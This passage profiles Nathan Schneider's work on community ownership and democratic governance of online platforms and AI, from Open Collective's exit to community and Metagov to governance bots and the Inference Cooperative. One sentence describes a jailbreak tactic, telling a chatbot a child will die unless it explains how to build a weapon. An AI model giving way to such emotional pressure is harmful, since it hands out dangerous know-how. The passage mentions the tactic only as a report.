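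Open Collective has been through the process. Its platform lets groups raise and spend money without setting up their own legal entity. A nonprofit called a fiscal host holds the money for them and charges a fee. Open Collective reported that by 2024 more than 3,500 groups were using the platform and had raised over $100 million. The company took a share of the hosts' revenue, but this made less and less sense for the hosts as they grew.

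Open Collective, which had taken venture capital, began to explore an exit to community in 2022. A group of fiscal hosts then created a nonprofit membership organization, the Open Finance Consortium, and agreed with the company to take over the platform. Open Source Collective, a host for open-source software projects, played a leading part. *The Buyout*, a summary of a 2026 FOSDEM talk by two of the people involved, calls the takeover a "coup" against the original investors and says a host used its position to negotiate the deal.

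The hosts could do this because they were already organized and the platform needed their business. Thousands of scattered users would have found it much harder. "Community" here primarily means institutions that represent the groups using the platform. Schneider's definition allows for this arrangement, but it doesn't give each user a vote.

The exit also did not solve the problem of income. Shannon Wray, the platform's head of operations, wrote in *Governance & Community* (2026) that the organization was still struggling to establish itself and become financially sustainable. She was due to speak in March 2026 about the new structure and what the organization had sacrificed along the way.

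### Metagov and the software experiments

A community that owns its platform still has to make decisions, and most online software offers few ways to make them. In "Modular Politics," a 2021 paper, Schneider, Primavera De Filippi, Seth Frey, Joshua Tan and Amy Zhang pointed out that popular platforms have no equivalent of juries, term limits or formal debates. They proposed letting communities assemble their own systems of governance from small software components. For example, a community could connect a component that runs elections to one that chooses juries at random, so that anyone banned by an elected moderator could appeal to a jury. It could later replace either component, or take both to a different platform. This would require developers to agree on a common technical standard.

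The collaboration on this paper led to Metagov, formally the Metagovernance Project, a network for research and experiments in online self-governance. Its members hold weekly seminars and have started dozens of joint projects, including Govbase, a catalog of how online groups govern themselves. Schneider has been part of its core group since 2019 and became board chair in 2023, succeeding the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig.

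At MEDLab he was also trying out simpler tools, such as CommunityRule, a web app for groups that have never written down how they make decisions. According to MEDLab's *Collaborative Governance*, it offers nine templates for a basic structure, and a group adapts the one closest to what it wants. A gardening club that chose an elected board, for example, would need to say who can vote, how long board members serve, and how to change the rules. The members can then share the result, which serves as a simple set of bylaws.

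Schneider designed the app through workshops with open-source software communities and mutual-aid groups, whose members help one another directly. Strangers have since used it in ways he didn't foresee. The app helps people write rules but can't enforce them. If a club votes out the administrator of its online forum and that person refuses to leave, members can cite their written rules, but the app can't revoke the administrator's access.

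With Modpol, short for "modular politics," Schneider tried to build group decision-making into the software itself. Modpol is an add-on for Minetest, an open-source multiplayer game in which players build things out of blocks. Normally, whoever runs a game server decides who may play and what they may do. Modpol lets players form groups and vote on each other's proposals, and the software carries out the result. Schneider recalls that the developers rewrote the code several times after noticing that they had kept the assumptions they were trying to escape.

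He concedes that neither tool has found widespread or lasting use. He considers adoption a good test of whether a project fills a real gap, and both have so far failed it. People may not want to spend time governing an online group, or they may want to but find these tools awkward. Schneider seems to favor the second explanation, since he is raising money for more inviting versions.

The lab has also helped communities use software that others built. From fall 2024 to spring 2025 it ran the Open Social Incubator, a program for experienced community organizers who wanted to move to open social networks such as Mastodon and Bluesky. Mask Network, a company that works on decentralized social media, gave $50,000, according to MEDLab's *Open Social Media*, and Colorado ReWild also contributed. Each participant wrote a "recipe" for setting up a community, and the lab collected them in the *Open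 Social Network Cookbook*. A beginner can follow some of the recipes, while others take more technical skill, according to MEDLab's newsletter *Collective Governance for AI*.

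## What is his role now, and what does he say about governing AI?

As of late 2026, Schneider is an associate professor of media studies at Boulder and the director of MEDLab. His department's page also lists him as co-associate director of the master's program in Media and Public Engagement. The lab's page lists him on the boards of Metagov, Start.coop and Waging Nonviolence, though the Waging Nonviolence listing may be out of date, since he wrote on his blog in September that he had "moved on" from the site. He writes regularly for America magazine. Since the fall, he has also been general manager of the Inference Cooperative, a small AI service he founded.

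MEDLab has a monthly radio show, *Looks Like New*, on the Colorado station KGNU. Its guests in 2026 included the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who talked about whether AI could serve communities. In August the lab published *Conflict Systems* (2026), a zine, or homemade booklet, on how online groups handle disputes. *Conflict Systems* argues that most such groups lack anything like mediation or due process, because the platforms they use treat conflict as a liability for the company. Its contributors have experience in fields including family law, digital courts and the facilitation of social movements.

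### Implicit feudalism

The zine takes up a problem from Schneider's 2024 book, *Governable Spaces: Democratic Design for Online Life*. The book's central idea is implicit feudalism, which his 2026 essay *Constitutional agents for online governance* defines as a widespread tolerance of centralized power with little accountability in online communities, from big platforms to small group chats.

Suppose a parent sets up a group chat for a school class. The app makes that parent the administrator, who can remove anyone, and gives the other parents no way to elect a replacement. Parents who dislike how the chat is run can put up with it or start another, where somebody else will have the same powers. On the Plutopia podcast, Schneider described this as practicing "a kind of choice among which Lord we will go to serve."

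Other writers use feudalism to describe the economic power of big technology companies. Schneider thinks the problem began earlier, before anyone made much money online. Running a server took expertise, so the people who had that expertise, or employed someone who did, held the power. They built the same hierarchy of permissions into the spaces they designed for everyone else.

He thinks this weakens democracy offline because civic associations now meet largely online, where their members no longer practice governing themselves. Most group chats plainly lack these habits of self-government, but it is harder to show how their absence affects democracy elsewhere. Americans had already been leaving unions and clubs for decades before they had group chats. Members who can easily leave an online group also have some influence over an administrator who wants them to stay, though they have much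 less on a large platform, where leaving means losing touch with everyone who remains.

Schneider's alternative is governable stacks, sets of technologies that the communities using them can control and change together. The parents in the example might elect an administrator for one school year and require a vote before anyone is removed. They would also need some say over the software and the server, or whoever ran those could overrule them. The title of an essay based on a talk he gave at Harvard in December 2023 summarizes his proposal: *Democracy On, Not Just Around, the Internet*.

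Schneider has seen how difficult this is as a member of Social.coop, a cooperative that runs a Mastodon server. Its members make decisions for its technical team to carry out, but he says the team sometimes does so very slowly or not at all. The people on the team are volunteers with small stipends, so the other members have little leverage over them.

### Dividing AI into layers

Schneider applied this thinking to AI in *Collective Governance for AI: Points of Intervention*, a zine that Metagov published in December 2025. He initiated and edited it, and more than a dozen people contributed. They object to talking about AI as one thing, because this makes it seem that only an enormous company could control it. A community that could never build a chatbot from scratch might still govern one part of the process.

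The zine's first layers are a model's design, data, training and later tuning. Others cover the outside information and tools a model can use, the computers it runs on, and the interface people see. There are also layers for public policy, culture, and the connections between systems that different communities govern. For each layer, the zine suggests strategies and points to existing projects.

One real case is READ-COOP, a European cooperative that, as Hypha's *The Other AI* notes, looks after Transkribus, an AI tool for transcribing documents. A late draft of the zine also cites the agreement that ended the Hollywood actors' strike, in which a union won limits on how studios use AI. Another of its examples is Oz, a farming tool that Land O'Lakes, an American farmer-owned cooperative, developed with Microsoft. The cooperative may govern its own data while still depending on Microsoft for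 much of the rest.

That dependence is a problem for the whole approach. The zine suggests that control of one layer could spread to others, for instance if organized users pressed companies to change how they train their models, but it mostly asks readers to imagine such effects. It also defines collective governance broadly, as whatever "makes structures of power accountable to those affected by them." Its examples range from electing a board to holding a potluck. A definition this broad makes it hard to tell which examples give people power over the decisions that matter most.

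### Fixed rules or an AI agent?

In his February 2026 essay on constitutional agents, Schneider partly reversed his position on how communities should enforce their rules. He also gave the essay as a talk at ETHBoulder, a new conference.

Schneider had long held that online self-government needs a base of deterministic software, which always produces the same result from the same inputs. Majority voting works this way, since 51% always wins. A judge's ruling is nondeterministic because it depends on interpretation and can't be known for certain beforehand. He thought a good system needed both, but wanted deterministic code at the base to carry out decisions. If a community votes to remove its administrator, the software should do so, whatever that person or the technical team prefers. This reasoning was behind modular politics, his earlier proposal to let communities assemble their governance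 from software components.

He admits that the strategy "has not caught fire as we had hoped." Decidim, a platform for citizen participation in cities, depends on the rare government willing to give up some power. Blockchain organizations that run on fixed code have suffered from hacking and from people who follow the letter of the rules for private gain. Complicated rules also favor those who understand them, which brings back the power of experts.

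Two developments made him reconsider. The AI company Anthropic had published a constitution that explains in nearly 30,000 words of ordinary prose how its chatbot, Claude, should behave. Schneider was struck that the company had chosen an essay over a long list of commands. Meanwhile, people were using OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent operate a computer, to run technical systems by describing in plain language what they wanted.

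He therefore imagines giving each online community a governance bot with a constitution that its members write. The constitution might require a two-thirds vote for amendments, and describe the community's values to guide the bot where the rules are unclear. The bot would use whatever administrative powers the platform already offers. A majority of members could change the rules by agreeing on new wording, without needing a programmer.

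Schneider calls this a reluctant conclusion. Models carry biases from their data and design, and they can give different answers to the same request. He had also seen OpenClaw users cause "all kinds of mayhem" by handing their computers to an agent. Metagov's research suggests that AI in governance may not even save work, because people then have to manage the bots.

He hopes that a well-written constitution could compensate for a model's biases, and that a supermajority of members could override the bot. But something has to enforce the override. If the bot does it, members are relying on the system they want to correct. If separate software does it, the community again depends on fixed code, at least for the decision that matters most. Someone also has to host the bot and choose its model, and that person could easily become another unelected administrator.

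### Treating Claude as a person

Schneider returned to Claude's constitution that same month in *America* magazine. He accepts that calling a chatbot a tool makes more sense than calling it a person, but thinks treating it as a person may be wiser in practice. Anthropic has concluded that it can govern Claude more effectively by shaping its character than by giving it instructions without reasons. People who try to break a chatbot's safeguards also address it as a person, for example by telling it a child will die unless it explains how to build a weapon.

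Schneider also cites precedents for nonhuman personhood from outside computing. The law treats corporations as persons, and Indigenous communities that regard rivers and mountains as kin have often looked after them well. Schneider, who is Catholic, points out that Christians believe in a God who is present to them in a personal way, so personhood doesn't always require human biology. He suggests that personhood may be best understood as developing through relationships.

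The constitution also contains an apology. Anthropic writes that it is making Claude in a "nonideal environment," with competition, limited time and immature science. In his blog post *On Claude's Constitution*, Schneider describes this as the company apologizing to its chatbot for capitalism. He argues that an ethical machine will notice when its maker's conduct departs from the values it has learned, and that the apology seems meant to help Claude tolerate the difference. He concludes that leaving AI to for-profit companies contradicts the idea of AI personhood, since "a person will expect to be treated as more than a product."

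Treating a chatbot as a person because it then behaves better is a practical policy, and it doesn't establish that the chatbot has any claim against being sold. Corporations, Schneider's own example, are legal persons that investors buy and sell. If Claude did have such a claim, a cooperative that owned it would face the same objection. Schneider's case against for-profit ownership is stronger when it rests on people's interests. He discloses in the essay that he uses Anthropic's coding tool for his lab's prototypes and is waiting for a settlement payment because the company pirated three of his books to train Claude.

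### AI on campus

The University of Colorado agreed to a ChatGPT deal worth about $2 million. Schneider says the university consulted almost nobody, and he and his colleagues managed to delay the deal. Some of them wanted the campus to offer no AI at all. He sometimes feels the same way, but he thinks ignoring the technology leaves others in control of it.

In *A defunct email service as a template for campus AI*, Schneider proposes BlitzMail, an email system that Dartmouth College built for itself, as a model for AI at universities. By the early 2000s, students used BlitzMail constantly at terminals around the campus, and they also helped develop it. A student collective formed in 1998 made a web version, and another student made a program for people off campus. Schneider wants students to have a similar part in AI, by helping to maintain a university's servers and deciding how to balance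 speed against environmental impact.

BlitzMail also shows the risks. The off-campus program broke six years after its developer graduated, and students in London were annoyed with the alternative. Dartmouth shut down its own servers in 2012 and moved to Microsoft because a local system couldn't keep up with the global network. Schneider acknowledges this but thinks the system was worth having because it shaped how a generation of students first experienced life online. He also cites the historian Joy Lisi Rankin's finding that Dartmouth's early computing culture sidelined women, so local control gave some students much more of a voice than others.

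In June he went further and proposed a cooperative that many universities would own together. The proposal, *An inference cooperative for academic AI*, takes its name from inference, the step in which a trained model answers a user's request. The member universities would elect a board and share the servers, while each campus set its own policies. By default, the chatbots would help students understand a problem step by step before producing an answer. After readers commented, Schneider added that students should choose their own representatives on the board from the start.

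All of this assumes that AI is useful enough to be worth governing, and by August he wasn't so sure. *AI, I tried to love you* describes about a year of his experiments with it. Coding agents let him build prototypes for tens or hundreds of dollars that would once have cost thousands, but hardly anyone used the prototypes. He suspects they were less interesting because he had made them without other people. AI was good at finding research news and transcribing his handwriting. But a conference rejected an abstract he had drafted with chatbots, and he decided that using them had let him get away with inferior thinking. He also tried to design a course that used AI as much as possible, then gave up because he couldn't see how students would learn more.

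His overall verdict was "Meh." As he says, these are one professor's impressions, and someone with a different job might reach the opposite conclusion. He still thought people could make AI tools that are loyal to their users and help people work together. He added that people can more or less ignore AI for most of what is valuable in life.

### Can a cooperative afford it?

The most serious objection to Schneider's program is cost. Training one of the most capable AI models costs far more than cooperatives have been able to raise. Even noncommercial developers need a government or a rich partner. Apertus, a fully documented model from Swiss public universities, had public backing. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American nonprofit, publishes its data and code but relies on Google and Nvidia for computing, according to Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now*.

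Schneider proposes skipping the training and using open-weights models, which some companies release for anyone to download and run. He says these are often only months behind the most advanced models. A cooperative could rent servers to run them, and its costs would rise with use, so it wouldn't need much capital at the start. He estimates that universities could pay no more per user than they do under recent deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. But AI tools generated the financial models behind this estimate, and he writes that he "cannot fully stand behind" them. He also recognizes that the universities might become liable for the chatbots' answers to students.

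Running a model for many people is expensive too. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* says the project, which offers Apertus to the public, set aside more than 115,000 hours of specialized chip time for one month. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would come to $230,000, not far below the largest grant Schneider lists for his lab. But a cooperative with that many users would also have more people paying dues.

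He soon tested the idea on a much smaller scale. In late September, while the talks with universities continued, he registered a web address for the Inference Cooperative. In *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den*, published that November, he jokingly apologizes for founding an AI startup. He built it from existing open-source tools with the help of an AI agent, and had a basic chatbot service running within a day or two. His account names no human co-founder, although he had written in August that a founder without at least one co-founder was a red flag. Friends and students tested the service early on, and members have since contributed code.

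Dues start at $5 a month, and many members pay $15, according to the Inference Cooperative. Every member gets a vote and $15 of credit each month. Members can choose models that run on renewable power, or models that run in encrypted form so that even the cooperative can't read what they type. A member who pays $5 and uses the whole credit may cost the cooperative more than they contribute, and the cooperative says its prices will have to change as use grows. Fifty members paying $15 each would bring in $750 a month, which is enough to test the idea but too little to show much about how a service for a whole university would work.

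The first charter gave Schneider all the power, much like that of the administrators he criticizes, but required a new charter once the cooperative had 50 members. That took about a month. Members can now adopt binding policies and dismiss him as general manager. He is harder to separate from the organization's legal structure, because Metagov sponsors the cooperative and he sits on Metagov's board.

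Open-weights models make AI affordable for a group this size. The cooperative's members can choose among these models, but they have no say over what data went into them, and the companies that make the models could stop releasing them. Schneider admits that the models are "still stained by stolen data and dirty energy," and hopes that the cooperative can demand better as its purchasing power, now very small, grows. In November the Platform Cooperativism Consortium, Scholz's organization, gathered more than 160 people in Bangkok to discuss cooperative AI. Co-operative News' *Co-ops and their allies gather in Bangkok to shape AI* (2026) described the challenge as turning "scattered experiments" into an economy that people can govern together.

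The members have at least begun to take on some of the decisions. The Inference Cooperative's Compute Working Group is to find out what kinds of servers members want and propose changes for them to adopt. In August, Schneider described mostly solitary experiments. He now says that AI has brought him together with other people, which he enjoys, though he also catches himself constantly checking on his agents.
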